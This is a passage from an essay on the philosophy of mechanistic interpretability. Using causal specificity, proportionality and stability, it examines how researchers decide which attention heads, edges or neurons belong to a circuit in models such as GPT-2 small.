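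Kaiser's objection about the cutoff therefore still applies when effects are measured exactly. It would matter little if networks resembled Simon's building, but the measured effects of heads and edges mostly taper off without a gap. The choice of cutoff then has to rest on something other than effect size, such as what the circuit is for.

Background conditions are also a problem for ranking parts by strength. Cutting the current stops a toaster, but the generator isn't part of the toasting mechanism. The nearest equivalent in a network is the core of mostly early-layer parts that Kervadec and colleagues saw selected for input after input. Ranking by strength would put such parts near the top of almost every circuit. A researcher could treat parts that matter about equally to every behaviour as background, but a part's strength for one behaviour doesn't show whether it is one of them, so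 the researcher would have to measure other behaviours too.

The objection about sterile effects is only partly right here, because it applies to strength of interaction but not to effect size on the output. Suppose a head responds strongly to the second "John" but no later part uses what it writes. The head interacts strongly with the parts that feed it, so Simon's criterion would group it with them, as it would group blood flow with the activity of nerve cells. But ablating the head would barely change the logit difference, so a criterion based on effect size would exclude it.

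Normalisation complicates this slightly. A head that contributes nothing to the choice can still have an effect of −0.02, because removing it shrinks the stream. The smallest part in the ten-part network does favour "Mary", and its effect is the same size, so a cutoff on absolute size treats the two alike. Their signs differ in this case, but a head that made the stream smaller would have a positive effect, also only because of normalisation.

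### Whether the boundary exists before anyone draws it

If a cutoff depends on what researchers want, the boundary of a mechanism may not be something they discover. William Bechtel argued in 2015 that scientists impose these boundaries as idealisations that help them construct explanations, and that "mechanisms as bounded entities don't exist". He based this partly on evidence that many biological processes have no characteristic time scale on which they begin and end.

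Kaiser contrasts Bechtel's view with the realist position, which Glennan defends and Craver seems committed to. Realists accept that scientists choose which phenomenon to study, and that a different choice would give a different mechanism. But they hold that once scientists have specified the phenomenon sufficiently, its mechanism has a definite boundary that no longer depends on anyone's interests. Kaiser also suggests that, on Bechtel's view, the world contains loose entities and activities but no mechanisms.

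That last worry is weak for neural networks, because someone who denies that circuits have real boundaries can still hold that the weights, the edges and the effects of ablating them are real. They deny only that any boundary around some of them is privileged.

Good evidence supports the realists' claim that the phenomenon affects the boundary. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searched a model built from the wiring of a fly's nervous system for the neurons required by two tasks, one concerning the oscillation of the motor output and the other its breadth. The search found ten neurons for the first task and four for the second, although the motor activity was identical.

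Researchers can more easily judge in a network than in an animal whether specifying the phenomenon is enough to determine which parts belong to the mechanism. Suppose they study GPT-2 small on the sentence about Mary and John, measure the logit difference between the two names, and take replacement values from the version with Anne. Each head then has one effect size, regardless of anyone's interests. But the researchers still don't know whether a head with a 0.5% effect belongs to the mechanism.

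A realist could answer that any effect is enough to make a part belong to the mechanism. That boundary is objective, but it includes nearly the whole network. Or a realist could say that the phenomenon needs a more exact description, such as producing at least 90% of the logit difference. In the ten-part network, the four largest parts and one more are enough for that, but the fifth could be either the part that contributes 0.2 or the one that contributes 0.1, so two different sets qualify. Researchers also added the 90% tolerance themselves to get a boundary, since it wasn't part of the original question of why the model chooses "Mary".

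*Same behavior, different mechanism* makes the tolerance explicit. It tests a set of units by replacing their activity with activity from a different input and measuring how often the output follows the replacement. It defines circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a chosen level, $\tau$. The paper applies this test to 30 small recurrent networks trained to determine whether a binary string contains an odd or even number of ones, all of which reached 100% accuracy. With $\tau$ at 0.9, the circuit size was two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

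A realist can accept that result, because the 30 systems are different and need not work in the same way. A harder case is a single language model whose circuit size, with $\tau$ at 0.95, went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training. The mechanism may have changed twice. But the best pair's success rate could also have dipped just below 0.95 and recovered, in which case the change in size would reflect the experimenters' choice of $\tau$ more than any reorganisation of the network.

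They also had to choose which components to search. For GPT-2 small, they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads, which settles the question exactly for those heads but leaves out the other 130. *ApproxBrain* illustrates the risk in such choices. Its search could remove 4,456 of 4,459 candidate neurons without losing the behaviour. This result is informative about the circuit only if the interface, meaning the neurons the experimenters had already decided to keep, couldn't produce the behaviour alone. Otherwise it reflects how they defined the interface.

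There also need not be a single set of edges to find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports many functionally equivalent subgraphs for the same behaviour. A coarser evaluation, based only on where the edges start, groups these subgraphs together, so they appear to be one faithful circuit. The paper concludes that presenting a single discovered circuit as the explanation overstates the evidence. A realist might reply that the network performs one computation, and that each subgraph is a different part of it that would suffice alone. That seems right, but the mechanism would then be the whole computation, and its boundary would again include nearly everything.

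The realists are right that effect sizes are objective once researchers have settled the phenomenon, the units and the method of ablation. But at least in dense networks, a circuit's boundary also depends on how small an effect researchers choose to leave out, so Bechtel is right about the boundary.

### From effect sizes to circuits

Interpretability researchers usually choose the tolerance without saying much about it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, so every node and edge is either in the circuit or out of it. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Aaron Mueller objects that researchers apply an arbitrary cutoff to continuous effect sizes to separate causes from non-causes.

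Mueller considers a possible defence of current methods. Ordinary examples of causation are yes-or-no, such as whether a bottle breaks, so defenders might say that puzzles about them don't matter for networks, where a cause can influence how strongly something happens. David Lewis had moved in that direction by 2000, when he defined causation as influence on the manner in which an effect occurs. Mueller replies that the puzzles also arise when effects are continuous, and that imposing a cutoff makes them worse.

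The puzzle that bears most on circuits is that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. The ducking depended on the boulder, and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved. Something similar can happen with measured effects in a network. Suppose that part A makes part B add 0.50 to the logit difference and part C subtract 0.49. B and C each have a large effect, but A's net effect is only 0.01, which falls below almost any cutoff. The resulting circuit would include B and C but leave out the part that drives them.

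Mueller found a gap of this kind in a circuit from Pythia 70M, a small language model. Samuel Marks and colleagues had looked for the sparse features that lead the model to continue a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Their circuit combined two mechanisms, one that copies earlier elements of the list and one that promotes the next item in a sequence. The second mechanism began at a feature in the fourth attention layer that had no incoming edges, so the circuit did not show how the model had recognised a sequence.

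Mueller reran the method with the activity of that feature in place of the logit difference. The new circuit contained a chain of features leading up to it. The earliest respond to particular numbers, the next to series of numbers in any order, and the next to increasing series. Another chain picks out commas, then commas in lists of numbers. The new circuit also indicated that the feature mainly handles numerical sequences, which is narrower than its original description. The behaviour relies on these earlier features, but measuring only the final output had left them out.

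Keeping everything also has drawbacks. Mueller's second circuit included features that respond to numbers inside citations, which may reflect the texts used more than the way the model counts. Adding every such local dependency would soon make the graph too large to understand. A complete list of effect sizes would avoid the cutoff, but a list covering only single parts would still miss their combined effects. *Same behavior, different mechanism* could test every combination of 14 heads, but GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and their $2^{144}$ combinations are far too many to test.

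Mueller recommends keeping the local dependencies that most shorten the description of what the network does, and searching on more varied inputs so that features peculiar to one kind of text drop out. How many to keep depends on the purpose. Editing or pruning a model may require only the parts with a measurable effect on its output, but predicting its behavior on unfamiliar inputs also requires at least some of the parts that act only on other parts.

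## Causal specificity as a measure of relevance

The heart has a larger effect on whether a person can complete a word than almost any part of the brain, but it doesn't control which word they give. Philosophers of biology call this kind of control causal specificity, and some of them use it to pick out the few causes that deserve attention from the many that an outcome depends on.

### Dials and switches

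James Woodward illustrated causal specificity in 2010 with a radio. The power switch and the tuning dial both affect what comes out of the speaker, but the switch only turns the sound on or off, while the dial has many positions, most of which bring in a different station. A cause is specific, in this sense, to the extent that it has many settings that produce different effects, as the dial does.

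*Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology* (Weber, 2017) quotes Woodward's definition of causal specificity in full. Under this definition, the cause and the effect must each have several possible states. Each state of the cause should lead to only one state of the effect, not too many states of the cause should lead to the same state of the effect, and most states of the effect should result from some state of the cause. This pattern must also hold under intervention, so that setting the cause to a given state produces the corresponding state of the effect. Woodward took the idea from David Lewis's account of causation as influence, but uses it to compare causes. Weber adds that specificity comes in degrees, because causes differ in how many states they have and in how close their mapping to the effect is to one-to-one.

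Biologists face a problem much like the one about circuits. A cell needs DNA to make a protein, but it also needs enzymes, energy and other machinery, and some philosophers argue that no principle favours DNA over the rest. Their opponents reply that changing the DNA sequence changes which protein the cell makes, while changing the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA mostly slows or stops the process.

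Woodward also described a second sense of specificity, in which a cause has only one effect and the effect has only one cause. Smoking is unspecific in this sense because it has many effects. A cause can be specific in one sense but not the other. If the tuning dial also altered the volume, it would still give fine control over the station but would no longer have only one effect. Similarly, a head might determine exactly which name a model produces and also help it close brackets.

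### Specificity in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned the first sense into a number. They used information theory, which measures uncertainty about a variable $E$ by its entropy:

$$H(E) = -\sum_i p(e_i)\log_2 p(e_i)$$

The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and two tosses have 2. The specificity of a cause $C$ for an effect $E$ is the amount of uncertainty about $E$ that disappears when someone sets $C$:

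$$I(E;\hat{C}) = H(E) - H(E \mid \hat{C})$$

The hat means that an intervention sets the value of $C$, overriding whatever normally determines it. Without the intervention, a common cause of $C$ and $E$ could make a part look informative even if it has no effect on $E$.

Suppose that a part has four equally likely settings and each one produces a different output. Before anyone sets the part, the four outputs are equally likely, so $H(E)$ is 2 bits. Once the setting is known, no uncertainty remains, so the part's specificity is 2 bits. Now suppose that three of the four settings are harmless and the fourth stops the output. The output is normal with probability 3/4 and absent with probability 1/4, which gives

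$$0.75 \times \log_2\tfrac{4}{3} + 0.25 \times \log_2 4 \approx 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 \text{ bits.}$$

The second part is necessary for the output in a way that the first may not be, but it gives less control.

Bourrat objects in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity* that the formula captures only the range of a cause's influence. For example, a gene in one strain of bacteria might have four equally common variants, two of which make the bacterium resistant to an antibiotic. In another strain, the gene might have two equally common variants, one resistant and one not. Both genes score 1 bit for resistance, but replacing a variant with a different one at random always changes resistance in the second strain and does so only two times out of three in the first.

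Bourrat therefore applies the one-to-one idea to the values of a single cause and a single effect, and uses a second quantity, $H(E \mid \hat{C}) + H(\hat{C} \mid E)$, to measure how far the mapping is from one-to-one. It is 0 when the mapping is one-to-one, as for the second strain, and 1 bit for the first strain. I think the first measure is more useful for a network. An attention head's activity is a long list of numbers that can vary in many ways without changing the next word, so nearly every head would be far from one-to-one.

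### Which settings to count

Both measures depend on how likely each setting is. Griffiths and colleagues point out that the specificity of a cause isn't well defined without these probabilities. In their simplest model, four DNA sequences are equally likely, and each leads to a different RNA when the copying enzyme is working, which is half the time. The DNA and the enzyme then score 1 bit each. If the enzyme worked 99% of the time, the DNA would score 1.98 bits and the enzyme 0.08, even though both would act in the same way as before.

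One option is to use the settings that actually occur in some population, but this can produce odd results. The fruit fly gene DSCAM gives rise to 38,016 different proteins through splicing, in which cells cut pieces out of the gene's RNA copy and join the rest in different combinations. For nerve cells from one fly, Griffiths and colleagues give splicing 15.2 bits, treating all the variants as equally likely, and DNA 0 bits, because all the cells have the same sequence. Weber also mentions the precursors of red blood cells, which make only haemoglobin. There is no actual variation for their DNA to explain, yet it does the same job there as in any other cell. Similarly, if the right answer is "Mary" in every test sentence about Mary and John, a head that copies names scores zero.

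The alternative is to count every possible setting as equally likely. Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, argues that this includes too many settings. Transfer RNAs match each three-letter stretch of a genetic message to an amino acid, the building block of proteins. Swapping them after every step of assembly would let one message yield any protein of the length it encodes, making transfer RNA as specific as DNA, but no cell does this.

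Weber proposes counting only "biologically normal" settings, which natural processes could produce with non-negligible probability and which leave the rest of the organism functioning normally. Mutations in DNA qualify, but constantly changing transfer RNAs don't. Even a modest range of mutations gives DNA a high score. Replacing two amino acids in a protein of 333 gives about 22 million variants, or 24.4 bits, which is more than splicing achieves in DSCAM. Counting every possible protein of that length would give about 1,440 bits.

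Stopping the heart fails the second condition because it kills the person, and the ordinary variation in heartbeat that remains makes no difference to whether the answer is "motor" or "motel". The heart therefore scores 0 bits, which excludes it without a cutoff or Craver's top-down condition.

Weber's conditions fit networks less well. The first is close to the matching requirement of Craver and colleagues, and an experimenter can meet part of it by replacing a head's activity only with values that the head takes on ordinary sentences. But no ordinary sentence changes only one head in a network, whereas a mutation can alter a single gene. If one head carries its activity from a sentence about Anna while the other 143 carry theirs from a sentence about Mary, every value is normal but the combination isn't. Weber rejects the equivalent intervention in cells, which is to swap only the transfer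 RNAs that build a single protein, because no natural process does this, even though the cell would survive. Read strictly, Weber's rule would exclude every experiment on a single head, so researchers have to accept normal values in abnormal combinations.

### A head that carries a name

Suppose one attention head in a language model copies a name from earlier in the sentence to the position where the model predicts the next word. Suppose also that one MLP layer does general work that every prediction needs, such as keeping the residual stream in the range that later layers can use, and that zeroing either component lowers the logit difference on the sentence about Mary and John from 4.0 to 0.5. An experimenter who measured only effect size would consider them equally important.

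Suppose the experimenter now replaces the head's activity with its activity from each of four other sentences in turn, whose right answers are "Anna", "Susan", "Emma" and "Kate". If the model produces the name that goes with each replacement, the head scores 2 bits. If the same four replacements in the MLP layer all leave "Mary" as the answer, the layer scores 0 bits. It scores 0.81 bits if one of the four damages it enough to make the answer wrong. Specificity therefore distinguishes the head from the layer where effect size does not, and it gives a better reason to leave the layer out of an explanation of why the model chose that name.

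Real layers are unlikely to divide so cleanly. A name has to pass through the early layers before a later head can copy it. If an early layer turns the token "Mary" into the form that the head reads, replacing the layer's activity with its activity from a sentence about Anna may well make the model answer "Anna", and the layer would then score as highly as the head. Kervadec and colleagues found a core of early parts that is involved in many predictions. Those parts might score well or badly on this test, depending on whether they pass on information about the answer.

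The number of bits also depends on how many alternatives a part handles, which is a poor guide to what it contributes. Suppose a third part detects which of the two names has already appeared twice and sends a signal that makes the later head avoid that name. The third part has two settings that matter, so it can score at most 1 bit, while the head that copies the name scores 2. But the third part determines which name the head copies. If the phenomenon is the choice between "Mary" and "John", there are only two outcomes, and neither part can score more than 1 bit. The ranking of the parts changes with the set of possible answers, so researchers need to fix that set before they compare scores.

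### Small but specific effects

Almost any part of a network can be made to look specific. Repeated runs of a network don't vary, so *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) attributes all the randomness to the sampling of inputs and interventions. For a single input sentence, $H(E \mid \hat{C})$ is therefore zero, and a part's specificity is the variety of outputs that its replacements produce. If the output is the model's exact list of probabilities, nearly every replacement produces a slightly different list.

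Two parts of a model could each have four equally likely settings, with each setting favouring a different name. When the first part favours a name, the model gives that name a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. When the second part favours a name, the model gives it 26.5% and each of the others 24.5%. If we calculate specificity from the exact probabilities, both parts score 2 bits, because each setting produces a different set of probabilities. If we calculate it from the name the model samples, the first part scores about 1.76 bits and the second less than 0.001 bits.

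Specificity on its own therefore doesn't measure the size of an effect. Size affects it only through how someone chooses to describe the output. Lüchinger (2022), in *Searching Probabilistic Difference-Making within Specificity*, similarly finds that a measure of specificity is not strictly correlated with a measure of how much a cause changes the probability of its effect. A power switch can take the probability of sound from 0 to 1, the largest possible change, and still have a specificity of only 1 bit.

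Bourrat discusses a rule, due to Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz, that might remove the need to choose. It groups the states of cause and effect so as to keep the mutual information as high as possible and the entropies as low as possible. For the part with three harmless settings, the rule merges those three into one, and the score stays at 0.81 bits. The rule doesn't help with the faint part, because its four lists of probabilities all differ. Merging any of them would lose information, so the rule keeps all four. Bourrat adds that the best grouping for one experiment may be the wrong one for comparing several. Ranking the parts of a network requires such a comparison.

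Whether a small but specific effect should count depends on what is being explained. Someone explaining the model's exact probabilities has no reason to leave out the second part, since it shifts them systematically. If the question is only which name the model produces, the second part can be left out because its effect on the name is tiny, regardless of how specifically it affects the probabilities.

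### What a single replacement value can't show

Standard ablation compares two states of a part, intact and replaced, so it can yield at most 1 bit of information. It can show that the output depends on the part, but not whether other values of the part would produce other outputs.

Drawing the replacement from many different sentences supplies the missing settings, but effect size doesn't capture which output followed which replacement. The experimenter would have to record that too in order to estimate specificity, because averaging effect size over many pairs of inputs gives only the typical size of the change. Effect size also isn't a fixed property of the part. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that it depends on which pairs of inputs the experimenter samples.

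Some interpretability experiments already come close to measuring causal specificity. For example, *Same behavior, different mechanism* used a success rate on its odd-or-even networks. If odd and even replacements are equally common, and errors are equally common in both directions, a 90% success rate corresponds to about 0.53 bits of mutual information, out of a possible 1. The same procedure with names instead of odd and even would measure almost exactly what Griffiths and colleagues define.

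Other researchers use "specificity" differently. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) studies networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. Its specificity score measures how concentrated the effect is within the rebuilt image when an experimenter changes one of those numbers. This is closer to Woodward's second sense, one cause with one effect. A number would get a low score if each of its values changed the whole image in a different way, even though it would give fine-grained control over the image.

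### Ranking parts and drawing a line

Weber uses specificity to select causes in three steps: list everything that makes a difference, drop whatever normal interventions can't alter in the required way, and keep the causes with the highest specificity. For protein synthesis, this leaves DNA and messenger RNA, the copy of a gene that the cell reads when it builds the protein. The last step needs no exact cutoff because the gap is so large, with about 1,440 possible bits for DNA against 15.2 for splicing in a gene well known for its splicing.

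Whether the heads of a network show such a gap is an empirical question, and the experiment limits how large the gap could be. With replacements from 100 sentences, no head can score more than 6.6 bits. If the scores decline gradually, as effect sizes mostly do, researchers can use them to rank the parts but will still have to decide how far down the ranking the circuit extends. Specificity alone provides only one cutoff, at zero. That cutoff excludes the heart but very few parts of a network, for the same reasons that Craver's test excludes few.

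The ranking of parts by causal specificity depends on how the experimenter treats the other parts. Suppose a network judges whether a string has an odd number of ones, and one part tracks whether the first half has an odd number while another does the same for the second half. The answer is "odd" when exactly one of the halves is odd. If the experimenter holds the second part fixed, setting the first determines the answer, and the first part scores 1 bit. If the second part varies freely, with odd and even equally likely, setting the first leaves the answer as uncertain as before, and the first part scores 0. The two parts together score 1 bit in either case. A ranking of single parts could therefore put both of them at the top or both at the bottom, although the network computes the answer in the same way.

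## Proportionality and stability as measures of relevance

A cause is more specific the more finely it controls an effect. A description of a cause is proportional when it includes the detail that the effect depends on and no more. A causal relationship is more stable the wider the range of circumstances in which it holds. Philosophers use proportionality and stability to choose between true causal claims, so both might give a reason to keep one part of a network in an explanation and leave out another.

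### The pigeon and the scarlet target

The standard example of proportionality comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A trainer has taught a pigeon to peck at targets of any shade of red and no other color. When the pigeon pecks at a scarlet target, Yablo prefers to say that it pecked because the target was red rather than because it was scarlet, since it would also have pecked at a crimson one.

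By his definition, a property is proportional to an effect if it meets two conditions. First, if something more general had been present without the property, the effect would not have occurred. Second, if the property had been present without some more specific version of it, the effect would still have occurred. Scarlet fails the first condition, because the pigeon would have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. Red meets both, because the pigeon would have ignored a coloured target that wasn't red and would have pecked at a red one that wasn't scarlet.

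Woodward's *Explanatory autonomy* (2018) restates the idea in terms of variables and interventions. On his minimal standard, X causes Y if some intervention on X changes Y. The claim about scarlet is therefore true, because replacing the scarlet target with a blue one stops the pecking, but it doesn't convey that other reds also produce pecking. Woodward therefore treats proportionality as a matter of degree. Other things being equal, we should prefer claims that more fully represent how the effect depends on its causes, without implying dependencies that don't exist.

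This can also be measured in bits. Suppose that the pigeon sees one of eight equally likely colours, four of them shades of red. There is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it pecks. Learning whether the target is red removes the whole bit, while learning whether it is scarlet removes only 0.14 bits. But learning the exact colour also removes the whole bit. Woodward accepts this result. A full list of colours, with a rule for which ones produce pecking, captures the dependence as well as "red" does, but less concisely.

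An attention head in GPT-2 small adds 768 numbers to the residual stream at each token. If later parts of the model respond only to which name those numbers favour, then "the head favours Mary" is proportional to the model's choice of name, and the exact numbers, like the shade of red, are more detail than the explanation needs.

### Franklin-Hall's objection

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality can't determine the right description, because it puts too few limits on the variables. Woodward's 2010 version requires roughly that each value of the cause go with a different value of the effect. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so a variable with only those two values meets the requirement as well as one with the values red and not-red.

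Requiring the variable to cover all the possibilities would exclude scarlet/cyan, but the best variable would then be too broad. The pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum. A variable with the values "red target or food or tickling or stimulation" and "none of these" covers more possibilities than red does, so it would meet the requirement better. Franklin-Hall finds such explanations nearly empty, because they barely specify what made the pigeon peck.

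Adding stability doesn't help. The lumped relation holds only under certain background conditions, such as enough light for the pigeon to see the target, but those conditions can be written into the variable, so that its first value means that one of the complete circumstances in which the pigeon pecks has occurred. This variable is proportional and exhaustive, and nothing could disrupt its relation to pecking.

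Anyone could define the same variable for a language model. One value would cover every pattern of activity in the network that leads to "Mary", and the other would cover all the rest. This variable would meet all three standards perfectly without giving any information about how the model computes its output.

Woodward replies that target colour, food and tickling are distinct variables, because an experimenter can set each one independently. Blindfolding the pigeon would break the route from colour to pecking but leave the route from tickling intact. A single variable that lumps the three together can't represent this, so it captures fewer dependencies than separate variables do. The scarlet/cyan variable also misses dependencies, because it omits every other colour.

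This is a good answer to the lumping objection, and it carries over to networks, where experimenters can ablate one head and leave the others alone. But the same reasoning favours the finest description available, since that always represents at least as many dependencies as a coarser one. Woodward replies only that the coarse description is no worse when the finer detail makes no further difference. He also applies the standard only to explanations that someone can produce, which excludes, for example, a derivation of stock prices from particle physics.

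That second limit matters less for a neural network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that only the amount of computation required restricts what researchers can observe and change inside an artificial network. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons in its MLP layers. An experimenter could ablate each one in turn and list the effects, though testing every combination would be far harder.

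Woodward's standard favors including more components in a circuit, because leaving out a head with an effect of 0.02 omits a real dependency. Proportionality gives a reason to drop needless detail about a component, but not to drop the component itself.

### Detail that makes no further difference

Woodward uses the term "conditional irrelevance" for the relation that permits a coarse description. Suppose two sets of variables, X and Y, both make a difference to an effect. Y is irrelevant conditional on X if, once the values of X are fixed, no change to Y that is consistent with those values makes a difference to the effect. For example, the molecules of a gas affect its pressure, but once the temperature and volume are fixed, almost any rearrangement of the molecules leaves the pressure unchanged.

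Transformers contain exact cases of conditional irrelevance. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream, so if an experimenter fixes the stream at every token after layer 6, nothing in the first six layers can change the output. Given the stream, those layers are irrelevant to the choice of "Mary", but they still belong to any account of how the model gets from the prompt to the name. Conditional irrelevance can therefore show where an explanation may begin and how coarsely it may describe each stage, but it doesn't settle which parts belong to the mechanism.

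It also fails to separate small parts from large ones. In the ten-part network, the smallest part changes the logit difference by 0.02 whatever the other nine are doing. If the effect is only whether "Mary" is ahead, the smallest part makes a difference in just one of the 512 on-off combinations of the other nine, the one in which they are all off. Woodward allows a factor to count as approximately irrelevant despite rare exceptions like this one. But because every part favours "Mary", the largest part also makes a difference only when the other nine are off, so approximate irrelevance gives no more reason to drop the smallest part than to drop the largest.

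Woodward concedes that costs and benefits may enter when an omitted factor is merely small or rare. He adds that its smallness is a fact about the world. He is right, but how small a factor must be before it stops being worth including is not a fact about the world. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, press this point with an example. If one brand of cigarettes causes slightly more lung cancer than the others, a variable that records the brand is more proportional than one that records only whether someone smokes. Someone who wants to avoid cancer may still sensibly ignore the brand, because the advice is not to smoke at all. Kinney and Lombrozo conclude that an account of proportionality should allow some loss of information, and they doubt that anyone can fix the acceptable amount without reference to people's aims.

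Woodward answered that he had in mind cases such as the gas, where the coarse description loses virtually nothing. Heads with small effects are more like the cigarette brands, because leaving out such a head loses a small but definite and repeatable amount of information.

### What counts as one part

Proportionality bears more directly on the size of the units into which researchers divide a network. Geiger and colleagues give a toy network with thirteen variables: four inputs, eight hidden units in two rows, and one output. They show that a circuit with only seven variables describes it accurately. One gate computes whether the first two inputs match, another computes whether the last two match, and the output indicates whether the two gates have the same value. Each gate corresponds to a pair of hidden units in the first row, and nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second row.

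The network has eight internal parts on one description and two on the other, and the choice of description also affects the results of ablation. When the inputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first hidden unit is active and its partner is at zero, so zeroing the first changes the answer and zeroing the partner does nothing. When the inputs are 0, 1, 0 and 0, the two units swap roles. Nothing later in the network depends on which of the two is active, so the pair is the proportional unit, just as red is the proportional colour.

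Redefining the variables can even remove a part's effect. Geiger and colleagues describe a second seven-variable model that translates exactly into the first. One of its two inner variables still checks whether the first two inputs match, but the other holds the final answer, which the output copies. Changing the variable that checks for a match therefore has no effect downstream, although both inner variables affect the output in the first model, which contains the same information.

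A cutoff on effect size can select entirely different circuits depending on the size of the units tested. Suppose that effects add up, that two layers contain twelve heads each, and that the cutoff is an absolute effect of at least 0.1. In layer A, every head has an effect of 0.05. In layer B, one head has an effect of 0.50, another has −0.45, and the rest have none. Testing individual heads selects only the two active heads in layer B, while testing whole layers selects only layer A, because its total effect is 0.60 and layer B's is 0.05.

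| Unit | Layer A | Layer B | What the experimenter keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 0.60 | 0.05 | Layer A |
| Single heads | 0.05 each | 0.50, −0.45 and ten zeros | Two heads in layer B |

The two circuits have no head in common. Neurons can be a more extreme case. If an MLP layer in GPT-2 small had an effect of 0.6 spread evenly over its 3,072 neurons, each neuron's effect would be about 0.0002, and none would pass the threshold. A researcher who instead found the effect in a few sparse features might keep those features.

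By Woodward's standard, heads are clearly the better choice for layer B, because the figure for the whole layer doesn't show two large dependencies. For layer A, the whole layer would be the better choice only if later parts responded to the sum of the heads' outputs and nobody cared which head supplied what. Researchers could test whether later parts respond that way by exchanging activity among the heads while keeping their sum fixed.

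### Stability, and two heads with the same average

Woodward describes stability as whether a causal relation would continue to hold if background conditions changed. For an attention head, the background includes the prompt and the activity of the rest of the network. The simplest measure of stability is the share of prompts on which ablating the head has roughly the same effect. Another is the standard deviation of the effect across prompts, with a lower value meaning a more stable effect.

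*Measuring Causal Invariance Formally* (Bourrat, 2021) proposes two measures of invariance, a closely related property, based on information theory. Bourrat says that information theory suits variables whose values are unordered categories and fits ordered or numerical ones poorly. His measures should therefore work better for studying which name a model produces than for studying how large its logit difference is.

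In a model whose logit difference is 4.0 on every prompt, ablating one head might always lower it by 0.5, while ablating another lowers it by 5 on one prompt in ten and has no effect on the rest. Both heads have a mean effect of 0.5, so a cutoff on the mean would keep both or drop both. The standard deviation of the effect is 0 for the first head and 1.5 for the second.

Without the steady head, the logit difference is 3.5 and the model still answers "Mary" every time. The right answer depends on the less stable head, because without it the logit difference falls to −1.0 on a tenth of the prompts and the model answers "John".

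The occasional head's mean also depends on the mix of prompts. If only one prompt in fifty were of the relevant kind, the mean would fall to 0.1. An experimenter with a cutoff of 0.3 would then drop the occasional head and keep the steady one, although neither head had changed.

Suppose the prompts where the occasional head matters are the ones in the passive voice. Its effect on those prompts is always 5, so it is perfectly stable across them. Franklin-Hall similarly obtained stability by including the conditions in the variable. Restricting the claim to passive prompts is informative because a researcher can identify them without first running the ablation, whereas restricting it to "prompts on which this head matters" would be empty.

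High stability isn't a sign of relevance to a particular task either, because a part that every prediction needs will have a steady effect on every task.

### Testing a circuit on variants of its task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested the stability of whole circuits in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They used four tasks: the indirect-object task, simple addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and must then name the contents of one box. They wrote 32 variants in all, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter of each task while keeping the task itself the same.

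For each variant, they estimated every edge's effect on 600 prompts and built a circuit from the top 5% of edges. They then ran that circuit on 200 test prompts from another variant. Their faithfulness score is 1 when the circuit alone matches the full model and 0 when it does no better than a model with everything ablated. They counted a failure only if the circuit scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than the sampling noise. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

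| Task | Each circuit works on the other variant | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that one task. Counting both directions for each pair, 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. The indirect-object task did worse, with both circuits working on the other variant in only 3 of its 21 pairs.

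The largest reported drop was in Qwen, where a circuit found on questions about the first object in the prompt scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. For the intermediate positions, transfer weakened as the distance between the objects grew, so these circuits lost stability gradually.

A one-way success may mean that the mechanism for one variant includes the mechanism for the other, or that the two are distinct and partly overlap. Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that failed in both directions as the strongest evidence for different mechanisms within one task. Even for those pairs, the median overlap between circuits (shared edges as a fraction of all the edges in either) was 0.45, compared with 0.55 for pairs that succeeded in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that succeeded in both. If two circuits of equal size have an overlap of 0.45, each contains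 about 62% of the other's edges.

Some of the failures may come from fixing the circuit size at 5% of edges. An edge that ranks just inside the top 5% on one variant may rank just outside it on the next, which changes the circuit even though the network's use of the edge hardly changes. A test that kept more edges would probably find more circuits that transfer, since a circuit containing every edge works on every variant.

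A high score on a mixed set of prompts doesn't show that the model uses a single mechanism either. The researchers searched for a circuit in Llama on an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts, and the one they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were also in both single-task circuits, 15% were in the addition circuit only, and 55% were in the entity-binding circuit only.

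Averaging effects over all the prompts combines mechanisms in this way, and it can also partly miss a mechanism that few prompts use, as with the occasional head. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for them before looking for circuits. Their clustering separated the two variants in all seven pairs that failed both ways, but only four of those pairs gave circuits that clearly differed in what they could do. Random grouping produced a visible difference in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

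Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ablation supports a claim about how an intervention changes some measure over the prompts tested, and that a claim about other prompts needs further assumptions or tests. On this view, a report of a circuit should include the range of prompts on which researchers have checked it.

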